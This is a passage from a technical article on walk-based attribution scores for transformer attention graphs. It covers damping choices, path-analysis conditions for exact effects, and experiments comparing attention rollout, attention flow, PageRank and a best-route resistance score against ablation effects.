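One remedy is to exclude the trap from the ranking, as Kim and Park do by setting aside the first few tokens as sinks. Another is to count visits before the walker reaches the trap. *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024) does this for a Markov chain of tokens with one absorbing state, which the walker can't leave. If Q contains the weights among the other tokens, (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each of them. Damping isn't needed because every walk eventually leaves these tokens. With token 1 as the trap in the three-token matrix, a walker from token 3 makes on average 2.9 visits to token 2. But this count includes repeat visits through token 2's self-loop, so a token that attends mostly to itself still scores highly.

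### Other ways to limit long walks

**Factorial weights.** Communicability replaces αᵏ with βᵏ/k!, where β is a positive number, so that the walk-sum becomes

βA + β²A²/2! + β³A³/3! + ... = e^(βA) − I

The factorial eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is finite for every β, even on graphs with cycles. Very long walks count for much less than under Katz's weights. On a row-stochastic graph, walks of more than ten hops account for about one part in 100,000 of the weight at β = 2, compared with one in 1,000 for Katz at α = 0.5. The average walk is still slightly longer (2.3 hops against 2). The ranking can still depend on β. In the four-token example, p1 overtakes p2 at β ≈ 0.83, just below the default of 1 that Benzi and Klymko recommend.

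Zamora-López and Gilson treat each of these formulas as a different model of how influence spreads, and advise choosing the one that matches the real system. Communicability uses the exponential, which describes spreading in continuous time. A transformer moves information in a fixed number of discrete steps, one per layer, so communicability is hard to justify as a model of that process.

**A fixed hop limit** is easier to justify on those grounds. A model with 28 layers can move information between tokens at most 28 times, whereas walks on a single attention matrix with self-loops can have any length. *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit with damping. It measures a head's indirect attention by adding the second, third and fourth powers of its attention matrix, with weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

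If α is small, a hop limit changes little. On a row-stochastic graph, walks longer than L hops carry a fraction αᴸ of the total weight, which falls below 1% at 7 hops for α = 0.5 and at 29 for α = 0.85. Rankings often stabilize in fewer hops. In the NASA network, Rehm and colleagues needed five hops at α = 1 and three at α = 0.4 to match the full ranking, apart from near-ties. Kim and Park found that a few hops gave almost the same order of tokens as the converged scores.

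**Row normalisation** divides each row by its sum. This prevents a walk from gaining weight as it gets longer, but if the graph has cycles, the total over all lengths can still be infinite. Normalisation also removes real differences in strength between rows. Suppose the raw weights of g on p1 and p2 in the four-token example were 0.09 and 0.01, because g depended only weakly on the prompt. Normalising restores 0.9 and 0.1, and p1 leads at α = 1. Without normalisation, p1 scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.154 and p2 leads with 0.306. Leaving the row unnormalised here has the same effect as damping that one hop by 0.1, so the choice to normalise needs as much justification as the choice of α. Experiments on generated text have tested what happens without normalisation.

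### How to choose α

Walk-based scores always converge on an acyclic graph, so damping them by setting α below 1 requires a reason other than convergence. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) builds such a graph from attention by linking each token only to later ones.

In graphs unrolled over layers, all routes from the input to the answer are equally long, so damping multiplies every score by the same factor and α does not affect the ranking. The weight given to residual connections does affect it. In graphs of features or generated text, routes differ in length, so α can change the ranking.

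One reason to damp is that influence fades at each step in a way the edge weights don't capture, as in Katz's reading of α as the probability that a link works. The right value then depends on what counts as a step. At α = 0.9, a ten-hop chain of sentences keeps 35% of its undamped weight. If we split every sentence into two nodes, the chain becomes twenty hops long and keeps 12%, although the text is the same. A value that works for sentences therefore can't be reused for tokens without adjustment.

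Edge weights are only estimates, and their errors accumulate along a walk. Kim and Park prove that replacing one row-stochastic matrix with another changes the PageRank scores by a total of at most α/(1 − α) times the largest total change in any row. This factor is 1 at α = 0.5, 5.7 at 0.85 and 19 at 0.95. This bound is a worst case, but it means a high α is safer when the edge weights are accurate.

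The most direct approach is to fit α to ablation results. We would compute scores for a range of values on one set of prompts, choose the value whose ranking best matches the measured effects, and test it on new prompts. We should also include the direct-edge ranking in the comparison, to check whether propagation helps at all. We would learn little from a single pair of tokens. If ablating p1 has a larger effect than ablating p2, we know only that α should be above 0.417. Ablation measurements are also noisy, so we would need many prompts to tell nearby values apart.

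No published study appears to have done this on a language model's token graph. The closest is Kim and Park's test of a method for saving memory. The method scores the tokens in a model's cache, the store of vectors that later tokens attend to, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. On Qwen3-8B, they tried α = 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 and measured the average score on sixteen long-text tasks. At each compression level, from 10% to 90% of the cache, the three averages were within 0.4 points of each other.

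This is weak evidence that α doesn't matter for explanation. Kim and Park multiply each PageRank score by the size of the token's value vector, and much of the method's performance comes from this second factor. Using it alone lowered the score by only 0.4 points when they deleted half of the cache, and improved the results when they deleted a quarter or less. The test also leaves out α values below 0.75, where the ranking in the four-token example flips, and a task score can stay the same even when the order of the retained tokens changes.

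## When does a sum over walks equal a real effect?

No value of α can make a walk-sum accurate if multiplying weights along walks and adding the results is the wrong way to combine influence. It is the right way in a linear system, where each node's value is a weighted sum of other nodes' values plus a contribution of its own:

x = Ax + e

Here the coefficient A[i,j] is the change in x_i when x_j rises by 1 and node i's other inputs stay fixed. It can be negative. Solving x = Ax + e for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹e, so entry [i,j] of the inverse is the change in x_i when e_j rises by 1.

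### The case where the sum is exact

Geneticists and economists developed such models in the first half of the twentieth century, and path analysis uses them to split an effect into parts. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The direct effect of j on i is the coefficient A[i,j]. Each longer route from j to i contributes the product of its coefficients, and the indirect effect is the sum of these products. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

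*Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa, 2011) gives the matrix of total effects as A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹A. This is the walk-sum matrix with α = 1. In one of the paper's examples, eight routes lead from the first of six variables to the last. One is the direct edge, and the other seven make up the indirect effect.

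If we read the weights in the four-token example as coefficients, p1's undamped score of 0.64 is its total effect on the answer, of which 0.1 is direct and 0.54 passes through g.

Damping makes this answer wrong. With α = 0.5, the direct part becomes 0.05 and the indirect part 0.135. Doubling both restores the direct effect but leaves the indirect effect at 0.27, half its true size. In general, once we rescale the scores to correct the direct effects, the effect along a k-hop route is αᵏ⁻¹ times its true size. Damping a linear system makes sense only if the coefficients are all too large by the same factor.

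Even in this ideal case, the effect of an ablation depends on the node's value as well as the walk-sum, because setting x_j to zero changes x_i by −W[i,j]x_j. If p1 had a value of 0.1 and p2 a value of 1, ablating p1 would lower the answer by 0.064 and ablating p2 would lower it by 0.36, although p1 has the larger total effect per unit.

The edges must also be direct effects, measured while the intermediate nodes stay fixed. Suppose an experimenter changed p1, let g change in response, and recorded the whole change in the answer (0.64) as the edge from p1. Propagation would then give 0.64 + 0.54 = 1.18, counting the route through g twice. Walker and Ewetz avoid this in their perturbation method by keeping the generated text the same when they replace an earlier sentence.

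The exact result therefore requires four things:

- Each edge weight is a signed direct effect, in units that fit the next edge.
- The weights stay the same when an input changes.
- The effects of different inputs add up.
- The graph contains every route.

Transformers violate all four to some degree.

### Attention weights are not effect coefficients

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that the size of a token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times the length, or norm, of the vector the head computes from that token. A token with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 2 therefore contributes more (0.2) than one with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 (0.06).

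Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a 12-layer model without a causal mask. The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large attention weights but contributed little, because heads that gave it more weight tended to compute shorter vectors from it. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The model also computed shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, although it gave both about the same attention.

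A value-norm correction replaces each attention weight with the length of the weighted value vector. This removes a known distortion, especially at attention sinks, but it doesn't always improve predictions of ablation effects. Jin and colleagues applied it to a best-route score. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation with measured effects fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.67 to 0.65 for a Llama model. On synthetic tasks, the correction made little difference.

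One possible reason is that length ignores direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The exact coefficient of an edge is a matrix that turns one vector into another. If attention patterns were fixed and the model had no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, multiplying these matrices along each route and adding the results would give the exact output. With a single number per edge, a two-hop route can look strong even when the second head's matrix maps the first head's entire output to zero.

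Edge weights from ablation are closer to real effects, but multiplying them along a walk doesn't necessarily give a real effect. Suppose replacing p1 lowers the log-probability of g, and replacing g lowers the log-probability of a. The product of these two drops isn't the effect of p1 on a, because the first edge's output is a change in the log-probability of g, while the second edge's input is the replacement of g.

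Even the unit of measurement then affects the ranking. Expressing log-probabilities in bits instead of natural units multiplies every edge by 1.44 and every two-hop walk by 2.08, which has the same effect as multiplying α by 1.44. If the weights in the four-token example were raw log-probability drops, switching to bits would by itself move the top rank from p2 to p1 at α = 0.4. Scaling each row to sum to 1 removes the dependence on units, which is a good reason to do it, but it also has a drawback.

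### Attention patterns change with the input

When a token changes, both the vectors and the attention weights can change. Write v_j for the vector from token j and Δ for a change. The output of a head at token i then changes by

Σ_j A[i,j] Δv_j + Σ_j ΔA[i,j] (v_j + Δv_j)

A sum over walks on the original attention weights can represent only the first part. Jin and colleagues note that if attention were fixed, influence would be linear, and attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices, would be the right way to add it up.

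A simple example of the second part uses single numbers in place of vectors. Token a attends to j with weight 0.6 and to k with weight 0.4, and both have the value 2, so the head's output is 2. The fixed-weight calculation predicts that deleting j would lower the output by 1.2, but in the real model softmax raises the weight on k to 1 and the output stays at 2.

A sum over walks can also miss a real effect. Suppose a's attention weights on two tokens with values 1 and −1 are 0.9 and 0.1, giving an output of 0.8. If changing some earlier word swaps the weights, the output becomes −0.8. The earlier word has a large effect even if none of its content reaches the answer. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in their feature graphs, so those graphs omit such effects too.

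### Effects that depend on one another

Transformers also rescale vectors, usually before each block, which makes the contribution of one component depend on all the others. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If we set the second component to zero before dividing, the result is (1, 0), so the first component rises from 0.6 to 1.

Nonlinear units cause a similar problem. Suppose u and v are both 1 and a unit computes max(0, u + v − 1). Its output is 1, and deleting either input reduces the output to 0. Each input therefore has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. If the unit computes min(1, u + v) instead, deleting either input changes nothing, but deleting both reduces the output from 1 to 0.

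Linearity can be checked without a graph. In a linear system, the effect of ablating two prompt tokens together equals the sum of their separate effects. If the joint effect is very different from that sum, no choice of edge weights or α will make a sum over walks match all three measurements.

Research on causality has met the same difficulty. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment*, a 2019 paper on causal linear models, notes that a total effect is in general a function and is a fixed number only in a linear model. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) redefines the two concepts for nonlinear models. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variable keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have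 had if the cause had changed.

As *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) explains, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model without interactions, but they may not when there is an interaction. For example, if y = x + m + xm and m = x, raising x from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 3, but the direct and indirect effects are only 1 each. The remaining 1 appears only when x and m change together, and a sum over walks doesn't include it.

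Other components can also compensate for an ablation. A signed graph can sometimes represent this. If a component adds 1 to the output but triggers another that subtracts 0.6, removing the first lowers the output by only 0.4, and the signed sum over walks is also 0.4. But a backup component may become active only when the main one is missing. Its edge to the output has weight zero on the original prompt, so the graph doesn't show that it will take over.

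### What absolute values and row scaling hide

The errors so far come from the model's behaviour. Two more come from common ways of preparing the graph.

**Cancellation.** Suppose p raises two intermediate nodes by 1 each, and the answer draws on them with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The effects cancel, so changing p leaves the answer unchanged. The propagated score depends on what we do with the negative weight:

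| Treatment of the negative weight | Propagated score of p |
|---|---|
| keep the sign | 0 |
| set it to zero | 0.5 |
| take the absolute value | 1 |

Only the signed score predicts the effect of changing p. The absolute score measures how much activity passes from p to the answer, whether positive or negative. It can still help us choose which nodes to study, since ablating just one of the intermediate nodes would change the answer.

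Walker and Ewetz set negative weights to zero because propagating them can produce unstable sizes, alternating signs and cancellation. In a linear system, cancellation is a real effect that a score should include. But their concern is reasonable when the weights are noisy. If two routes have estimated strengths of 5.0 and −4.9, each with an error of up to 10%, the total could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.1. A biased score may then rank tokens better than an unbiased but very noisy one. In their experiments, the clipped and scaled version mostly did best.

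**Row scaling** removes differences in strength between rows, as in the four-token example, and these differences can be very large in generated text. Suppose a model generates two sentences, g1 and g2. Replacing the first prompt sentence lowers the log-probability of g1 by 4.5, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.5. For g2, the drops are 0.045 and 0.005. The first replacement makes g1 about 90 times less likely but g2 only about 4% less likely. Perhaps g2 is a stock phrase that the model would write after almost any prompt.

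After scaling, both rows contain 0.9 and 0.1. If the answer draws equally on g1 and g2, half of the credit that reaches the prompt passes through a sentence that hardly depended on the prompt.

Scaling is harmless only when each node's row includes everything that determines its value and we divide each signed contribution by that value to get its share. When we multiply these shares along a route, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the route's correct share of the answer. For g2, the row would need an extra entry for the model's general tendency to write such phrases, and most of the credit would stop there.

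### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about the first of these problems, the gap between attention weights and effects, well before the current methods appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that learned attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. In trained models, they could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that standard attention modules don't provide meaningful explanations.

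Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but rejected the second argument. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Alternative weights are also easy to find when a classifier reduces a text of 179 words to a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one.

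Their experiments gave mixed support for attention as an explanation. On two news datasets, replacing the learned weights with equal weights lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. The learned weights barely affected performance there, so they could hardly explain the model's predictions. On hospital records of patients who might have diabetes, the same replacement lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

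Wiegreffe and Pinter then transferred the weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But on a second medical task, the alternative weights did as well as the learned ones.

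These experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer over states that already combine information from several words. A high weight on a word's position may therefore reflect neighbouring words. Propagated scores are meant to solve the same problem in transformers.

Later work supports part of each position. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that multiplying attention weights by their gradients predicted the effect of removing words better than attention alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses ablations to learn how much each attention head should count. The resulting combination of attention weights identifies important tokens about as well as methods that require much more computation.

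Raw attention weights are an unreliable measure of effect, but they contain enough information to predict effects after calibration. Whether they count as an explanation is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which also notes that the early studies mostly tested classifiers rather than models that generate text.

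### Propagated scores as a deliberate abstraction

Walker and Ewetz present their graph as a structured abstraction for tracing influence through generated text, without claiming that it reproduces the model's internal computation. They compare its linearity to that of other widely used approximations. On this view, a propagated score can still rank tokens correctly even though its assumptions are broken, and experiments have to show whether it does. Jin and colleagues likewise set aside the dispute over attention and compare every score with the effects of replacing tokens.

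Passing tests such as rank correlations and deletion curves is a good defence of a ranking. It doesn't justify reading a score of 0.64 as an effect of 0.64, because these tests don't check the size of each effect.

We can also test the propagation step by replacing p1 twice, first keeping g fixed and then letting the model regenerate it. If propagation captures real indirect effects, the direct score should predict the effects better when g is fixed, and the propagated score should predict them better when g is regenerated. A test that always keeps the intermediate text fixed measures only direct effects, so it could penalise a propagated score for correctly including indirect ones.

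The interventions used to test a graph score need as much care as the score itself. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a common but naive way of switching off single attention heads with a corrected version that acts before the layer's output projection mixes the heads together. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The corrected method gave nearly the same ranking on separate sets of examples (ρ = 0.974), so the disagreement was not just noise. A graph score that matched one set of effects could therefore have failed to match the other.

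## Does adding up all routes through the layers find the tokens that matter?

The best-known propagated scores for transformers are computed on the token graph unrolled over layers. Since attention weights don't measure effects, only experiments can show whether these scores find the tokens that matter. The results depend heavily on whether the model has a causal mask.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

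Abnar and Zuidema proposed the two standard scores. Both start from the edge weights of the unrolled graph, R_ℓ = ½(A_ℓ + I), where A_ℓ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over heads.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer, L, down to the first:

R_L R_(L−1) ... R_1

As with matrix powers, entry [i,j] of the product is the total weight of all routes from token i at the top to input token j. Each row sums to 1.

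Attention flow treats the attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that can pass from it to the answer without exceeding the capacity of any edge. A route carries only as much as its narrowest edge allows, and routes that share an edge split its capacity.

For a two-layer example, suppose both layers use the three-token attention matrix from the first section, and token 3 gives the answer. Halving the weights and adding the residual share turns the row for token 2 into 0.15, 0.85 and 0, and the row for token 3 into 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65. Information from token 1 can reach the answer by three routes, depending on where it sits after the first layer:

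| Position after layer 1 | Layer 1 edge | Layer 2 edge | Product | Smaller edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| token 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| token 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.0325 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.1275 | 0.25 |

Rollout gives token 1 the total of the products, and flow gives it the total of the smaller edges. (Adding up the smaller edges works here because no two of these routes share an edge. In deeper graphs they do, and an algorithm has to find the best allocation.) The same calculation for the other tokens gives:

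| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention row | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rollout | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Flow | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Rollout ranks token 2 highest, while flow ranks token 3 highest. The flows add up to 1.5 because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every edge available each time.

### How many hops rollout counts

Rollout has no damping parameter, but it still weights walks by their length. If every layer had the same attention matrix A, the product would be

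(½(I + A))ᴸ = Σ_k C(L,k)/2ᴸ · Aᵏ

where C(L,k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of L. A route follows an attention edge in k of the layers and stays on the residual stream in the rest, and C(L,k) counts the possible choices. Katz's weights fall with every hop. These weights rise until about L/2 hops and then fall:

| Hops | Rollout, 28 layers | Katz, α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 15% |
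| 7 | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 15% | 1.8% |
| 21 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

(The Katz column assumes a row-stochastic matrix.) In a 28-layer model, rollout puts 91% of its weight on walks of 10 to 18 hops. Some of those hops lead from a token back to itself, so a 14-hop walk may visit far fewer than 14 tokens. Even so, rollout gives almost no weight to the case where information moves from a token to the answer in one hop and stays in place at every other layer.

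The peak at L/2 comes from the even split between attention and residual. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case, in which attention contributes a share λ_t at layer t. The number of hops behaves like the number of heads in L tosses of biased coins, where λ_t is the chance of heads on toss t. The average number of hops is therefore the sum of the shares. Over 28 layers, it is 14 with an even split, but would be 2.8 if attention contributed a tenth at each layer.

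If there are many layers and each share is small, the weights approach τᵏ/k! times a constant, where τ is the sum of the shares. Communicability uses these factorial weights, so it has some justification as an approximation to a deep model whose attention changes each token only slightly per layer. All of this assumes that every layer has the same attention matrix. When the matrices differ, their order also matters, and the number of hops no longer determines a walk's contribution.

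### Results on models without a causal mask

In Abnar and Zuidema's verb model, the final-layer correlation with ablation effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, against 0.29 for raw attention. But raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, nearly as high as both. On a sentiment classifier, the final-layer correlations with input gradients, measured on 100 sentences, were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

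These tests were limited. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that their only comparison was with raw attention, and that none of the benchmarks defined relevance independently of the network being tested.

Two later papers ran larger comparisons on BERT classifiers, which also lack a causal mask. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) replaced the capacities in attention flow with each attention weight times its gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a change in that weight, and set negative products to zero. Their method sends flow between all outputs and all inputs at once and scores each token by the amount that passes through it. The maximum total flow is unique, but there can be many ways to divide it among the tokens, so they added a small penalty that keeps every edge away from its limits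 and selects one division.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a total fairly among contributors. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because they define the value of a set of tokens as the sum of the flows through its members, and when values add up this way, each token's Shapley value is always its own flow. The proof makes the scores well defined but does not show whether flow matches the model's behaviour.

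Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, applied PageRank to the layered graph, with α = 0.85 throughout. Both papers masked the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability, so higher numbers are better:

| Score | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
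| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention only | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| PageRank, attention only | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Attention × gradient, no routes | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| PageRank, attention × gradient | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

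Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. Using attention alone, flow beat raw attention on four datasets and PageRank beat it on all five, mostly by small margins. Adding gradients improved flow and PageRank on every dataset, and the gradient versions that follow routes still beat the one without routes.

Propagation seems to help here, but how much depends on the method it is compared with. AttCAT, which combines attention, gradients and token features without computing routes, came within 0.02 of gradient-weighted PageRank on every dataset. On Yelp, the relevance method PartialLRP scored 0.443, higher than any other method in the table. *PR-XAI* leaves generalised flow out of its comparison, although its baseline figures are the same as in the earlier paper. In the published results, flow is far ahead of PageRank on IMDB (0.498 against 0.380), while PageRank is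 ahead by less than 0.01 on three datasets.

Azarkhalili and colleagues attribute their results to long-range dependencies. They padded film reviews with 100 to 200 tokens of neutral text on either side and checked how many of the top-ranked tokens stayed the same. Of the top 10% of tokens, gradient-weighted PageRank kept 71%, AttCAT 68% and raw attention 61%.

Another possible explanation is that PageRank may be acting much like a direct-edge score here. Their algorithm enters each attention weight in the graph in both directions, so a walker can move up the layers as well as down. On a graph like that, as α approaches 1, a node's PageRank becomes proportional to the total weight of its edges. At α = 0.85 the restarts still affect the scores, but comparing PageRank with that total would show how much of the performance comes from propagation.

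### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that both of their scores would favour early tokens in models with a causal mask, and suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Azarkhalili and colleagues restrict their method to models without a causal mask. Counting routes is the easiest way to see why the scores would favour early tokens.

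Without a mask, every input token has the same number of routes to the answer, because a route can pass through any of the n positions at each intermediate layer. Under a causal mask, information can only stay where it is or move to a later position. A token d positions before the answer then has C(d + L − 1, L − 1) routes through L layers. In the two-layer example, token 1 has three routes, token 2 has two and token 3 has one. With 28 layers, the token just before the answer has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷.

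Jin and colleagues prove what follows if every edge has the same weight c:

| Score | Value for a token d positions before the answer |
|---|---|
| Best single route | the same for every d |
| Attention flow | c(d + 1) |
| Rollout | cᴸ · C(d + L − 1, L − 1) |

The flow can't exceed c(d + 1), because only d + 1 edges leave the token towards positions that can still reach the answer. It reaches that limit because each of these edges can have its own separate route, which moves to a position in the first layer, stays there, and moves to the answer in the last layer. Rollout grows much faster, roughly as d to the power L − 1. Both scores rank the tokens from earliest to latest, even though all edges are equally strong.

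Equal weights are unrealistic, since softmax makes a token with more predecessors give each of them less. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, covers a more realistic case, in which token i gives each token it can see a weight of 1/i. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt. In a long prompt, without residual connections, the token's influence on the last position after H layers is proportional to

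(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every token has the same influence. With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the prompt has an influence score of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one in the middle and 0.11 for one at 90%. Residual connections add a spike at the final token because it keeps part of its own content at every layer.

Wu and colleagues prove that, without residual connections and with bounded model weights, all influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. An undamped walker on a single causal matrix also ends up at the first token. If each token can attend to only a fixed window of recent tokens, influence still converges on the first token, but more slowly.

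Some of this bias is a real property of the models. Chowdhury measured how sensitive the output of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model was to each position in a 2,048-token input. Sensitivity was high at both ends and low in the middle, and it correlated with the formula at 0.99. Switching off the model's position encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are, barely changed the pattern.

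The U shape was still there after training. Trained models show a related behaviour: they use information in the middle of a long text less well. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) explains this differently, tracing it to training tasks that require both long-term and short-term recall, although it finds that architecture also contributes. Under either explanation, a faithful score should show some preference for early tokens, but a score that reflects almost nothing else is a problem.

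### A test on models that generate text

Jin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice and proposed a best-route score, RIFT, that avoids the counting problem. They treat the edge weights of the rollout graph as electrical conductances, so an edge's resistance is 1 divided by its weight, and a route's resistance is the sum of its edges' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance route to the answer. We can compute all the scores with the ordered pass described earlier if each node keeps the lowest total resistance instead of adding up contributions.

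In the two-layer example, the route from token 1 through token 2 has resistance 1/0.15 + 1/0.3 = 10. The route that stays at token 1 has resistance 1 + 20 = 21, although the product of its weights is slightly higher (0.05 against 0.045). A single very weak edge counts against a route more under resistance than under a product. The scores for the three tokens are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.33.

The test covered four models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Most prompts were synthetic lookup tasks. They list records such as "river: M" among filler prose, and the model must give the letter that belongs to a key, such as "river". In the two-hop version, the key leads to a word and the word leads to the letter. In the first-value version, a key appears twice with different letters and the model must give the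 first. The remaining prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with one-word answers.

For each prompt, Jin and colleagues chose 12 tokens, including those that mattered for the answer and others that didn't, and made the two random replacements described earlier. In the synthetic tasks, they measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the correct letter over an alternative. On Wikipedia text, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They then averaged the absolute values of the two changes.

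They had expected effective resistance, a score that lets current spread over every route at once, to do best. In an exploratory phase it did badly and the best-route score did well, so they fixed the code, sample sizes and success criteria before running the comparison again on 576 new prompts. This makes the result more convincing than if they had chosen and tested the method on the same data.

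The best-route score's correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across nine datasets of 64 prompts. No baseline exceeded 0.37 in any of them. All 27 planned comparisons, with rollout, flow and simple closeness to the answer, favoured the best route. By task, the average correlations were:

| Task | Prompts | Best route | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
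| One-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the best-route score ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. None of the three baselines did so in more than 13.

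Much of the score's success comes from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. On the synthetic tasks, it did no better than a simple indicator that marks the relevant records, though on Wikipedia text it beat a similar indicator (0.68 and 0.67 against 0.61 and 0.60). Its lead is also smaller with other targets. When the target was either of two gradient-based measures of influence, rollout matched or beat it for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in one synthetic layout.

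The all-route scores mostly reflected token position. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the scored tokens exactly from earliest to latest. In Llama, its correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55. For rollout, the correlation was between −0.91 and −0.54 across all models. The measured effects were nearly unrelated to position (correlations of −0.19 to 0.12), partly because the design allowed relevant records to appear anywhere.

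When Jin and colleagues cut the graph off after its first two layers, rollout still favoured late tokens, and its correlation with closeness was 0.59. With all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66, meaning rollout favoured early tokens. This fits the theory, in which every extra layer multiplies the routes from early tokens.

A token's flow can reach the answer only through the last layer's edges from positions at or after that token. In the instruction-tuned 1.7B model, this was the only limit that mattered, so a token's flow was exactly the sum of the answer's last-layer weights from that token's position onwards. Earlier tokens always scored higher because their sums included more terms. The flow calculation took about 73 seconds per prompt, but summing weights from a single row of the last layer would have given the same result.

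### How different is the best route from a direct edge?

A route may pass through any number of intermediate tokens, but in 94–100% of the prompts, the best route from the token that contains the answer moved between positions only once. The information stays at its own position for some layers, moves straight to the answer position, and stays there. The success of the best-route score therefore gives little support for propagation through intermediate tokens.

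Most of the Qwen3 jumps on the synthetic tasks (87%) also happened at one particular layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in both smaller models. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model reads the retrieved value there, though they haven't tested this by intervening on the layer.

If one jump is enough, the largest attention weight from the answer to a token in any layer should do nearly as well. This direct score came close in three of the nine datasets, where it trailed the best route by 0.05 or less, but across all nine the gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Averaging the attention over layers instead of taking the maximum did significantly worse than the best route in eight datasets. The product of the weights along the single strongest route trailed by 0.01 to 0.10. The widest route, which counts only a route's weakest edge, tied with the resistance score in four datasets and trailed by 0.04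 to 0.06 in the others.

A relay through another token can have lower resistance than a direct edge, even though each extra jump adds substantial resistance. Staying at a position adds between 1 and 2 per layer, while an attention edge with weight w adds 2/w. A direct edge with weight 0.02 therefore has a resistance of 100, whereas two jumps with weights of 0.1 have a total of only 40. Under the product rule, the direct edge scores higher than this relay.

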